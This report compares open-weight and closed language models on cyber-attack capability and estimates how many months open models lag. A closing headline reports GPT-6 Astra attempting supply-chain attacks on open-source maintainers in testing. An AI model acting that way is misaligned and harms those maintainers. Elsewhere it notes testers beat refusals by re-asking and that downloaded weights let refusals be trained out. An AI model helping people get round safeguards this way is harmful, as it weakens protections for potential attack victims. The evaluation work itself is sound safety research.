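# Comparing Open-Weight and Closed Language Models on Dangerous Capabilities When Training Details Are Undisclosed

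## What is being compared and what is kept secret

Some developers of large language models publish a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that, together with the model's code, are enough to run it. Others keep the weights private and let customers use the model through a chat page or a programming interface. Governments test both kinds for dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities that could contribute to severe harm, such as carrying out a cyberattack or helping to make a biological weapon. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the most capable models in the cyber tests AISI has run since 2023 have consistently had private weights.

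In July 2026, the UK's AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on a 32-step attack against a simulated corporate network. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most capable US closed models reached 28.5. The institutes did not explain the difference, and they would have had trouble doing so because developers on both sides publish little about how they train their models.

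### Weights, code and data

*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose developer supplies the complete weights, the tokenizer (which cuts text into the small units, or tokens, that the model reads), a full account of the architecture, and enough code to run the model on any input. It defines a closed model as a whole system that takes in text and produces text through a hidden procedure, which may involve one or more language models and other components.

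An open-weight model is a file of numbers, while a closed model is offered through a commercial service that may add hidden instructions, filters or web search. The service can also change from month to month, whereas downloaded weights do not change. Michaelov and colleagues cite a test of whether OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could recognise prime numbers, in which scores shifted by as much as 60% when the company replaced its March 2023 versions with the June versions.

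Kimi K3 changed from a closed model to an open-weight one in July. When the institutes published their assessment on 23 July, Moonshot had launched the model and promised the weights but had not yet released them. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, reported the release of the 1.56 terabytes of weights on 27 July.

People apply the word "open" to weights, code and training data, which causes confusion because a developer can release any of these without the others. With open weights, outsiders can run and alter the model; with open training code, they can see how the developer produced it; and with open data, they can see what it learned from. The model card for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* calls the model "open-weight" and, a few lines later, the first "open 3T-class model", as if the terms meant the same thing. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*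 (2026) reports that Moonshot released the weights, a technical report and parts of its infrastructure code, such as tools for running AI agents at scale. Moonshot did not release the data. NVIDIA (2026), which hosts a copy of Kimi K3, lists the size of the text training data and the methods used to collect and label it as "Undisclosed".

That is the usual pattern for the strongest open-weight models. A few developers disclose much more. The K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026), from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (and unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi models, despite the name), describes six models that the team released with 21.6 terabytes of training data, the training logs, the code, and 380 checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training). For the later stages of training, the team published the programs that regenerate the data. In the team's own tests, the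 largest model ranks first or second on most agentic and coding benchmarks against four other recent open-weight models, not including Kimi K3. In two pairs of the K2-Horizon models, both members trained on identical batches of data in the first phase, so a researcher who finds a difference within a pair can rule out that data as the cause. Nobody outside the companies can rule out training data in this way when comparing Kimi K3 with a closed American model.

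### What developers withhold

The K2 release also shows what other developers leave out. One omission is the data mix, the proportions of web pages, code, mathematics and so on in the training text. The K2 Team chose a web-heavy mix and reports that about 10 trillion tokens of its first-phase data were synthetic (machine-generated). Another is training compute, the amount of calculation used to train the model. Companies also rarely explain how they filtered their data. A developer worried about misuse might remove material on writing exploits, and its model would then do worse on cyber tests for a reason unrelated to its general ability.

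Another training detail is the choice of reinforcement-learning tasks. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a program checks the outcome, and the developer adjusts the weights to make successful behaviour more likely. The K2 Team names five areas in which it trained its largest model this way: search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and following instructions while knowing when to abstain. Training a model on hundreds of simulated networks would presumably raise its score on AISI's range, and an outsider could not tell from the score whether the gain came from that practice or from a broader improvement in ability.

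The last item is the use of other models' outputs in training. Training one model on another's outputs, called distillation, can pass on some of the other model's skill with much less effort than developing it from scratch. Developers do not always say whether they have done this, or which model they used.

The best evidence of how common this secrecy is comes from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a yearly exercise in which academics check companies' disclosures about their flagship models against 100 indicators. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third and latest edition, scored 13 companies and found an average of just under 41 out of 100. Disclosure was worst on the subjects that matter here. The companies earned 15% of the available points on the properties of their training data, 26% on compute and 31% on how they acquired data.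 Only IBM and the business-software company Writer disclosed how much compute the final training run took, and only IBM released code that lets outsiders train the model. None of the 13 adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported scores on, so the training data may have included test questions or answers, a problem known as contamination.

The table gives the scores for eight of the companies, as percentages of the points available.

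| Company and model | Weights | Data acquisition | Data properties | Compute | Model information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | open | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Meta, Llama 4 | open | 33 | 20 | 22 | 75 |
| DeepSeek, DeepSeek-R1 | open | 17 | 20 | 44 | 75 |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3 | open | 17 | 20 | 11 | 75 |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | closed | 33 | 0 | 11 | 0 |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | closed | 25 | 0 | 0 | 25 |
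| OpenAI, o3 | closed | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| xAI, Grok 3 | closed | 0 | 0 | 11 | 0 |

Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba clearly outscore the closed developers only in the last column, which covers matters such as the model's size and architecture. Publishing weights reveals most of that information. On data acquisition, Google does as well as Meta, and Anthropic does better than DeepSeek or Alibaba. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba each earned just one point for data properties, for stating how much data they used. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the five open-weight developers outscore the eight closed ones overall, but much of that lead comes from IBM and AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, which average 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba average 30.

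These figures call for some caution. The index covers flagship models as of May 2025, all older than those in the July 2026 cyber test. Moonshot is not among the 13 companies, and Zhipu AI, which makes the rival GLM models, did not answer the researchers' invitation. The widely reported fall in the average from 58 the year before is also hard to interpret, because 55 of the 100 indicators were new and only nine carried over unchanged. The low level of disclosure is therefore better established than the decline, and Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) rightly advised care in reading the drop.

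Companies keep training details secret for ordinary commercial reasons. Wan and colleagues point to copyright lawsuits, which discourage companies from describing their data, and to the view that compute is a competitive advantage. They also note that companies disclose the least about the models that, by outside estimates, took the most compute. These are the models that people comparing capabilities most want to understand.

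### How testers bring out a capability

Both government assessments rely on agentic tasks, in which the model acts through tools over many steps and sees the result of each. A model might scan a network, read the output, and pick its next command. To do this, it needs software known as a scaffold or harness, which gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. The coding scores on NVIDIA's page for Kimi K3, for instance, come from different scaffolds depending on the benchmark, including Moonshot's own Kimi Code, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

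A scaffold that works well for one model can impair another. Moonshot trained Kimi K3 to work with its earlier reasoning in its context, and NVIDIA instructs users to pass that reasoning back to the model at every turn. A tester whose scaffold discarded that reasoning would be running the model in a way its developer never intended.

Testers also have to set a token budget, which limits how much text a model may read and write in one attempt. AISI allows 2.5 million tokens per attempt on its short tasks and 100 million on the simulated network. A 100-million-token attempt with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 cost it roughly $85. Elicitation is the effort an evaluator makes, through prompts, tools or further training, to get the best performance out of a model. AISI made no special elicitation effort for the open-weight models it tested, and it says its results therefore probably understate those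 models' abilities slightly.

Safeguards also complicate the comparison. Model-level safeguards are refusals trained into the weights. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, for example, sometimes declined AISI's reverse-engineering tasks, which involve working out how a program functions without its source code, but the testers got past this by asking again a few times. System-level safeguards are the filters, monitoring and account controls that a provider runs around the model, such as a classifier that blocks requests for attack code. A developer that releases a model's weights cannot impose system-level safeguards on everyone who downloads them, and people who have the weights can often train the refusals out. In the Kimi K3 assessment, the institutes tested the US closed models with system-level safeguards switched off. The 28.5 steps therefore measure what those models can do, and a member of the public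 using them with the safeguards on might get much less.

### One exploit and a whole network

The two agentic tests in the July assessment differ considerably in how much planning they require. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, consists of 41 security flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model is given the flaw and must reproduce the crash, gain the ability to read and write memory at will, take control of what the program does next, and finally run code of its own choosing. This is hard, specialised work, and a model may fail many times before it completes one step, but the target never changes and the order of the steps is known in advance.

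The simulated network, called The Last Ones, is a cyber range, a mock computer system on which testers can safely let a model attempt a long attack. It has about 20 machines across four subnets, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need around 20 hours to complete it. The model starts with a foothold and must discover the rest of the network itself. It has to choose which machine to try next, remember early findings that become useful many steps later, and recognise when a promising route has stopped working. The task is planning-heavy because the model must work out the sequence of steps itself and revise it when steps fail.

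The step count is a rough measure of progress. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* explains that the later of the 32 steps need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge. A model that stops at step 17 has therefore done much less than half the work.

Every step on the range requires some technical skill as well as planning, so a model can stall because it has lost track of its plan or because it cannot break into the next machine. AISI acknowledges that it cannot distinguish the two from its records of how far each model got. Kimi K3 also trailed well behind on ExploitBench, which is a reason to doubt that weak planning fully explains its shortfall on the range.

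### Size, cause and risk

People who discuss results like these tend to conflate how large the gap is, what causes it, and what it implies for risk.

An outsider can measure the gap between an open-weight model and a closed one without knowing anything about their training, provided the test conditions are fair to both. The answer depends on the unit: a difference of 11.5 steps on one range is a score gap, and converting it into months of delay requires further assumptions.

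The step count doesn't show why a model stopped halfway through a network. Less compute, less practice on security tasks, weaker planning in general or an ill-fitting scaffold could each produce the same count. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested distillation as a possible explanation, but the institutes did not.

Risk depends first on what a model can do in absolute terms. Kimi K3 completed the entire range in one attempt out of ten, and UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended business networks if someone directed it and gave it a way in. That conclusion does not depend on how well the best closed models perform, but it is limited because the range has no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a route that its designers built in deliberately. The gap between open-weight and closed models affects risk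 through timing. AISI treats it as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to fix weaknesses before anyone can download models of similar ability.

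## Turning benchmark scores into months of lag

A gap in benchmark scores does not by itself show how many months one model is behind another. In tests by CAISI (2025), Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, scored 89.3% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 89.8%. On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 40.0% and GPT-5 scored 73.5%. Kimi K2 Thinking scored slightly higher on problems from the Stanford Math Tournament. CAISI gave no overall lag, and averaging the three differences would not have produced a sensible one, because two models can score within half a percentage point of each other on a test that nearly every strong model passes and still differ greatly in ability.

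To estimate the lag in months, researchers plot some measure of ability against release date, with one line for the best closed models to date and a lower one for the best open-weight models. The vertical distance between the lines on a given day is the score gap. The capability lag is the horizontal distance, or the time between closed models reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. Published estimates differ mainly in how they measure ability and in what they count as a match.

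### CAISI's item response model

Item response theory comes from the testing of students. If one student sits an easy paper and another a hard one, their marks are not comparable, but the pattern of who solved which question can still show who is stronger. CAISI treats each language model as a student and each benchmark task as an exam question. Every model has an ability θ, every task has a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

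p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. As ability rises above difficulty, the probability of success climbs towards 100%, quickly at first and then very slowly.

Nobody can observe θ or δ directly, so CAISI finds the values that best fit a large table of successes and failures. A task that only the strongest models solve gets a high difficulty, and a model that solves such tasks gets a high ability. Since abilities and difficulties share one scale, CAISI can compare models that were tested on different benchmarks. Its chart for DeepSeek V4 Pro pooled 35 models and 16 benchmarks, and V4 Pro was tested on nine of the benchmarks. Statisticians call this a one-parameter model because it distinguishes tasks only by difficulty. CAISI chose it because it is simple and predicts results well.

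CAISI (2026) estimated an ability of 1260 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 800 for V4 Pro, each ± 28 points. These points are a rescaled θ, with 400 points corresponding to a tenfold change in the odds of success. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so 50% means odds of 1 and 90% means odds of 9. Under the formula above, a model's odds on a task are e^(θ − δ), so the ratio of two models' odds on the same task depends only on their difference in ability. The difference here is 460 points, which gives GPT-5.5 10^(460/400), or about 14, times V4 Pro's odds of solving any given task. If GPT-5.5 solves a task half the time, V4 Pro's odds are about 1/14, and it succeeds about 7% of the time.

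The same 460-point gap implies quite different success rates on easier tasks. If GPT-5.5 succeeds 90% of the time on a task, the formula gives V4 Pro about 39%. On a task where GPT-5.5 succeeds 99% of the time, V4 Pro gets about 88%, and the two would look fairly close. A test made up of tasks this easy provides little evidence about which model is stronger.

The gap in benchmark averages will also be smaller than a factor of 14, because any benchmark includes tasks that both models nearly always solve and tasks that neither can solve, and these reduce the difference in the average. On CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of 285 difficult hacking puzzles, GPT-5.5 scored 71% and V4 Pro 32%, so GPT-5.5's odds of success were only about five times V4 Pro's.

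CAISI converts scores to months by finding a closed model that performed about as well as the open-weight one. V4 Pro roughly matched GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier, so CAISI estimated the lag at about that long. It also fitted a straight line through the successive record-holders from the United States and another through those from China, and the American line runs roughly eight months ahead. These lines group models by country, so the Chinese line can include closed models and the American line can include open-weight ones. The gap between them therefore only approximates the lag of open-weight models.

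If GPT-5 also scores near 800, the American frontier rose by about 460 points in the eight and a half months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, or about 54 points a month. An error of 50 points in V4 Pro's score would then change its estimated lag by about a month. The margin of 28 points covers the uncertainty in fitting these results, but not the possibility that different tests would have given a different score.

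### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, publishes its own scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It also combines many benchmarks into one number per model, but uses scores on whole benchmarks rather than individual tasks. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Comparing the best open-weight and closed models from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it found an average lag of four months and an average gap of 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11 points.

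Those two figures seem inconsistent. In data from September 2026, Epoch AI found that the frontier had advanced by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At that pace, an 8-point gain takes 8/14 of a year, or nearly seven months. Epoch also compares the 8-point gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out eight and a half months apart.

Most of the discrepancy comes from Epoch's rule for deciding when an open-weight model has caught up. For each day in the period, Epoch takes the best open-weight model and finds the most recent date on which the leading model was "not significantly better". To test significance, it randomly resamples its whole set of benchmark scores and refits the index many times. If the open-weight model beats the older leader in at least 5% of these reruns, Epoch counts it as having plausibly caught up. An open-weight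 model can therefore count as caught up with a closed model that is probably better. When Epoch required the open-weight model's best estimate to be strictly higher, the average lag rose from four months to six.

Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, shows how much the choice of rule can change the lag. In the September data it scores 151.0. Gemini 3 Pro took the lead on 18 November 2025 with 153.1 and held it until GPT-5.2 Pro arrived on 11 December. Under the strict rule, Kimi K2.6 has passed everything before Gemini 3 Pro and is five months behind. If it beat Gemini 3 Pro in just 5% of the reruns, the lenient rule would measure the lag from 11 December instead, shortening it to a little over four months.

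Under the lenient rule, noisier scores shorten the estimated lag, because they make it easier for a weaker model to win 5% of the reruns. Six months is the better central estimate for early 2026. The remaining gap between six months and nearly seven is unsurprising, because the frontier advances in jumps and 14 points a year is an average over almost two years.

Epoch gives two reasons to think even its preferred method understates the gap. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, and the index leaves out models that lack enough public results, including any unreleased models from the leading closed developers.

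Kimi K3 has since narrowed the gap. It scores 157.3 in the September data, about 5 points below Claude Fable 5, the leader when Moonshot released K3's weights on 27 July. No closed model had scored that high before GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March, so by the strict rule K3 was a little under five months behind. Converting the 5-point gap at Epoch's trend gives nearly the same lag, about four and a half months.

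### Crossing thresholds

A simpler method uses benchmark scores directly, without estimating ability. The analyst picks a score on a benchmark, notes when a closed model first reached it, and counts the months until an open-weight model did the same. The analyst then repeats this at regular score intervals, such as every five percentage points, across many benchmarks and averages the lags.

The method works on a composite index as well as on a single test. It gives the following results when applied to the scores in Epoch's September data at 5-point steps.

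| ECI score | First closed model to reach it | First open-weight model to reach it | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 135 | o1-preview, September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 4.3 |
| 140 | o1, December 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 update, May 2025 | 5.3 |
| 145 | o3, April 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking, November 2025 | 6.7 |
| 150 | GPT-5, August 2025 | GLM-5.1, April 2026 | 8.0 |
| 155 | GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 7.5 |
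| 160 | GPT-5.5 Pro, April 2026 | none by 1 September 2026 | more than 4 |

A completed lag can be assigned to the date it started or the date it ended, and the choice changes what it measures. The eight months between GPT-5 and GLM-5.1 could describe August 2025, when GPT-5 came out. In that case they are a forward-looking lag, which is how long open-weight models will take to match the best closed model at that time. The eight months could also describe April 2026, when GLM-5.1 came out. In that case they are a backward-looking lag, which is how far back one must go to find closed models no better than the best open-weight model at that time.

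Only the backward-looking lag can be known at the time. In the last row of the table, for example, no open-weight model had yet reached 160 when Epoch collected the data, so the forward-looking lag was still unknown. An analyst who dated lags by the closed model and left out the unfinished ones would get misleadingly short recent lags, because only the fastest catch-ups would be counted. CAISI and Epoch both report backward-looking lags. The time AISI hopes defenders can use is the forward-looking lag, which a backward-looking figure predicts only if open-weight developers keep the same pace relative to closed ones.

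Threshold crossing also tends to produce longer lags than matching a model to its nearest equal. By the strict rule, Kimi K3 was a little under five months behind in July, but the table shows a lag of seven and a half months. No open-weight model had previously scored between 152 and 157, so Kimi K3 passed all those levels at once, including some that closed models had passed the previous December. The longer figure measures how long a gap lasted before an open-weight model closed it.

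The results depend heavily on near misses. DeepSeek-R1 scored 139.7 in January 2025. With another 0.3 points, it would have reached 140 only 34 days after o1, and the lag in the second row would be 1.1 months instead of 5.3. Using many benchmarks and thresholds reduces the effect of near misses, but few benchmarks have results for every important model. The measured lag is too short if the first closed model that would have crossed a threshold was never tested, and too long if the missing model is open-weight. Someone therefore has to judge, for each threshold, whether the recorded model was plausibly the first to cross it.

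In spring 2026 the same procedure, applied to 17 benchmarks with about 110 usable crossings, put open-weight models four to six months behind on the nine public tests and eight to ten months behind on the eight private ones. This fits Epoch's warning about private benchmarks. Training on public test material is an obvious possible cause, though it is hard to prove from outside. Private tests also have weaknesses, since some of the eight are only partly secret, and evaluators who want to protect their questions often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, whose versions can perform slightly worse than the original. Four to six months probably understates the lag on new, unfamiliar tasks, but part of the difference between the two figures may come from how people run private tests.

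### The estimates side by side

CAISI's later work gives shorter lags than its report on V4 Pro. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) matched the model, released in June, to GPT-5.2 in overall ability and to Claude Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks. CAISI fitted a separate item response model for the cyber comparison, using only cyber benchmarks. These matches imply lags of about six months overall and a little over four months on cyber tasks.

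The fall from eight months to six should not be read as two months of catching up. Between May and July, CAISI dropped ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles on which V4 Pro had done badly, and added ExploitBench. The reports also cover models from different developers.

UK AISI and CAISI placed Kimi K3 on the cyber scale but gave no lag in months. They had only ExploitBench results, so the estimate has a wider margin of error than those for other models. In July, NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reported AISI's own earlier estimate of the cyber lag as four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. The most recent cyber estimate is from Epoch. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* ranks Zhipu's GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model on a version of the ECI restricted to cyber tests.

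| Estimate | Open-weight models and period | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, overall | best available, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months, about 7 points |
| Epoch AI, overall | best available, January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 by the strict rule), 8 points |
| CAISI, overall | DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | 8 months |
| Threshold crossing, public tests | spring 2026 | 4 to 6 months |
| Threshold crossing, private tests | spring 2026 | 8 to 10 months |
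| CAISI, overall | GLM-5.2, July 2026 | level with GPT-5.2, about 6 months older |
| CAISI, cyber | GLM-5.2, July 2026 | level with Claude Opus 4.6, about 4 months older |
| AISI, cyber | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, cyber | GLM-5.3, autumn 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

Press reports give larger numbers. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites Mozilla's September estimate of three to six months and suggests the lag could reach nine. The nine-month figure is an unmeasured guess about the effect of tighter chip controls and obstacles to distillation.

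Whether the gap is growing is less clear than its size. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* contrasted CAISI's May chart, on which the American and Chinese lines draw apart, with the index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, on which the gap stays roughly constant. Part of the confusion may be over units, because a constant lag in months becomes a growing gap in points when the frontier speeds up. A six-month lag equals 3 points at Epoch's trend for models without reasoning training, which was 6 points a year, and 7 points at the current pace of 14 points a year.

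The lags also change when measured in months, so a change of units can't explain everything. On Epoch's index, the threshold lags grew from about four months at the time of DeepSeek-R1 to about eight in April 2026. Kimi K3 then narrowed the gap between the leading open-weight and closed models, and AISI saw the cyber lag shrink over roughly the same period. A single strong release can shift these figures by months, so a trend based on a year of them deserves little confidence.

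### The dispute over CAISI's benchmarks

CAISI's estimate of an eight-month lag for V4 Pro drew the most criticism, partly because DeepSeek's own figures showed V4 Pro to be about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. On CAISI's scale, though, Opus 4.6 scores 199 points higher than V4 Pro, which means its odds of solving any given task are about three times as high.

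The scores below, in per cent, come from CAISI's runs.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 71 | 46 | 32 |
| PortBench (translating programs between languages) | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 79 | 63 | 46 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software faults) | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| FrontierScience (olympiad and research-level science) | 79 | 72 | 74 |
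| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 100 | 92 | 97 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 99 | 94 | 96 |

V4 Pro is ahead of Opus 4.6 on four of the last six tests and at most 5 points behind on the other two. On the first three tests, it trails by 14 to 17 points. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, argued that these three tests explain the large difference in CAISI's ability scores, and they questioned each one. CAISI ran V4 Pro on only part of CTF-Archive-Diamond and used the item response model to estimate the rest. PortBench is private to CAISI. For ARC-AGI-2, CAISI used a different scoring method from the public leaderboard.

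They are right about which tests most affect the result, and CAISI's weighting strengthens their point. CAISI weights five domains equally, then weights the benchmarks within each domain equally. If we count only the nine tests in the table, the hacking puzzles get a fifth of the weight because they are the only cyber test, ARC-AGI-2 gets another fifth, and PortBench gets a tenth. Together these three tests get half the weight, while the three mathematics tests, where V4 Pro does best, get a fifth in total.

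The specific complaints are less damaging than they first appear. Estimating part of a score makes it less certain, but the error could go in either direction. CAISI's ARC-AGI-2 scores don't match the leaderboard's, but they are comparable with one another because CAISI scored every model by the same method. The strong influence of these three tests on the result is also partly what the item response model would predict. All three models score above 90% in mathematics, where the curve is nearly flat and even a large difference in ability barely changes the score. That argument doesn't cover FrontierScience or SWE-Bench Verified, where scores have plenty of room to rise but the gap between V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 is still modest.

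PortBench is the hardest case because it is private, so outsiders can't check whether its tasks are fair, but developers can't train on them either. CAISI describes PortBench and the ARC-AGI-2 set as held-out and uncontaminated, although the ARC Prize Foundation calls the ARC-AGI-2 set "semi-private" because a few outside parties may have seen the tasks. CAISI also says it committed to its list of benchmarks in advance and did not choose them for their results, whereas DeepSeek selected the benchmarks it reported.

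GLM-5.2 is a second model whose developer's claim can be compared with results on a held-out test. Zhipu (now trading as Z.ai) placed the model's coding ability roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. In CAISI's runs, it scored 42% on the held-out PortBench, against 61% for Opus 4.8 and the 60% that Opus 4.6 had scored in May. It also trailed Opus 4.8 on the public SWE-Bench Verified, by 75% to 87%. Who runs the test therefore seems to matter, as well as whether the test is kept secret.

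Brand and Lambert's broader complaint is that CAISI and Epoch both run models in plain, standardised scaffolds instead of the ones their developers trained them to use, which could misjudge open-weight or closed models. Brand thinks the best open-weight models are close to the closed ones in real use, while Lambert thinks the closed models are further ahead than that. Both read Epoch's index as showing a gap that has stayed at roughly three to seven months since DeepSeek-R1, but they consider that picture incomplete too.

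Epoch's index also provides a check on the eight-month figure, since it uses a different mix of tests and presumably contains no PortBench results. In the September data, V4 Pro scores 149.2, just under the 150 of GPT-5, the same closed model that CAISI matched it with. That match therefore holds even if the objections to the three tests are right. But V4 Pro's lag doesn't represent open-weight models in general. Kimi K2.6, released four days earlier, scores higher on Epoch's index and was about five months behind by the strict rule.

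## Tests on long simulated cyberattacks

AISI's estimate that open-weight models are four to seven months behind in cyber ability combines two kinds of test. GLM-5.2 was about four months behind on short, self-contained tasks and nearly seven months behind on a long simulated attack. Weaker planning in open-weight models could explain the difference, but there are other possible explanations, and AISI has much less data from the long test than from the short ones.

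### AISI's short and long tests

AISI calls its short tests narrow tasks. Each covers one skill, such as cryptography, reverse engineering or finding flaws in a website, and AISI grades its difficulty by how much experience a person would need. Of the 70 tasks in the July 2026 comparison, 18 suit someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, 25 an apprentice with one to three years' experience, 19 a practitioner with three to ten years, and eight an expert with more than ten. A model gets five attempts at each task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and AISI compares average success rates.

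AISI has 96 narrow tasks but used these 70 so it could compare new models with old ones. When it ran all 96 with 50 million tokens per task, the open-weight models still matched the same closed models.

The long test is The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a mock corporate network. Models get ten attempts, each with up to 100 million tokens, 40 times the allowance for a narrow task. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the steps into nine milestones, ending with extracting sensitive data from a protected database. A long attempt produces more text than a model can take in at once, so the scaffold condenses the earlier history. If the condensed version omits a detail that matters later, the model has to find it again.

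A model's narrow-task score comes from 350 attempts at 70 different problems, while its score on The Last Ones comes from ten attempts at a single network. If one machine on that network requires something the model is bad at, all ten attempts may stop there. AISI found broadly consistent results on its other ranges, but because there are so few ranges, it still treats them as weaker evidence than the narrow tasks.

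### GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro

The table shows how AISI matched the two open-weight models to closed ones.

| Model | Narrow tasks | Lag | The Last Ones | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months | level with Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, April 2026 | level with Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months | below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | more than 7 months |

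GLM-5.2 kept up with the February closed models at all four difficulty levels of the narrow tasks, so its result doesn't come only from the easy ones. V4-Pro did much worse on the range than on the narrow tasks. Sonnet 4.5 was seven months older than V4-Pro and wasn't among the strongest closed models in cyber even when it came out, so V4-Pro's lag on the range must be longer than seven months, which is outside AISI's headline figure of four to seven months.

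The difference between GLM-5.2's four-month lag on the short tasks and its seven-month lag on the range matters less than it appears to. AISI measures lag by matching models, so the result can only be the age of a model it has tested. GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on the short tasks and Opus 4.5, released less than three months earlier, on the range, which accounts for the whole difference.

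In the step-by-step record, GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, where it stalled. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps in AISI's April test, according to the summary *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), so almost all the difference between the two models arose after step 11.

AISI can't tell whether the model stalled there because it lacked cyber skill or because it couldn't sustain its planning. GLM-5.2's fast start counts a little against the planning explanation, since a model that plans poorly might waste tokens from the beginning. But the later steps need longer sequences of actions, so weak planning might do little harm until then.

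Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, suggested more broadly in *Import AI 465* that open-weight models can seem strong while lacking some of closed models' ability to generalise. Anthropic sells closed models, so Clark has an interest in the question. V4-Pro's results fit his explanation better than GLM-5.2's do. But V4-Pro could also have produced those results if its developer had trained it heavily on short security exercises and hardly at all on whole networks.

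The narrow tasks also have a ceiling. In May, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026), Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded nearly every time on the longest tasks in AISI's narrow suite. On The Last Ones, they completed six and three out of ten attempts, respectively. The gap between an open-weight model and the best closed ones can therefore look larger on the range simply because the best models' scores on the narrow tasks are already near the maximum.

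### Kimi K3

Kimi K3 would have been a good test of whether the gap grows with task length, but it had no narrow-task score to compare with its range result. UK AISI and CAISI ran only two of their cyber tests on it, ExploitBench and The Last Ones, because of how it was hosted.

On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The leading US models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder. These scores include credit for partial progress. Kimi K3 did not reach the final stage, running code of its own choosing, on any of the 41 tasks, while the leading US models reached it on an average of 20.

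Chance would rarely produce a difference that large. Suppose one closed model solved 20 of the tasks and Kimi K3 solved none. If the two were equally able, either would have been equally likely to be the one that solved each of those 20 tasks, and the probability of the same model solving all 20 would be 2 × (1/2)^20, or about one in 500,000. Kimi K3's true success rate at the final stage could still be above zero, since a model with an 8% success rate on such tasks would fail all 41 about 3% of the time. The more serious limitation is that all 41 flaws are in one piece of software, so the benchmark is weak evidence about a model's ability to exploit other programs.

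Kimi K3's gap to the leading closed models also depends on how recent those models are. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* includes a social media post that gives ExploitBench scores of 57 for Mythos Preview, 41 for GPT-5.5 and 38 for Claude Opus 4.8. If those figures use the same scoring, Kimi K3 was 44 points behind the leading models of July but only 9 behind GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released in April. The closed models then moved further ahead. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* notes that OpenAI reported a perfect score for GPT-6 Astra in September.

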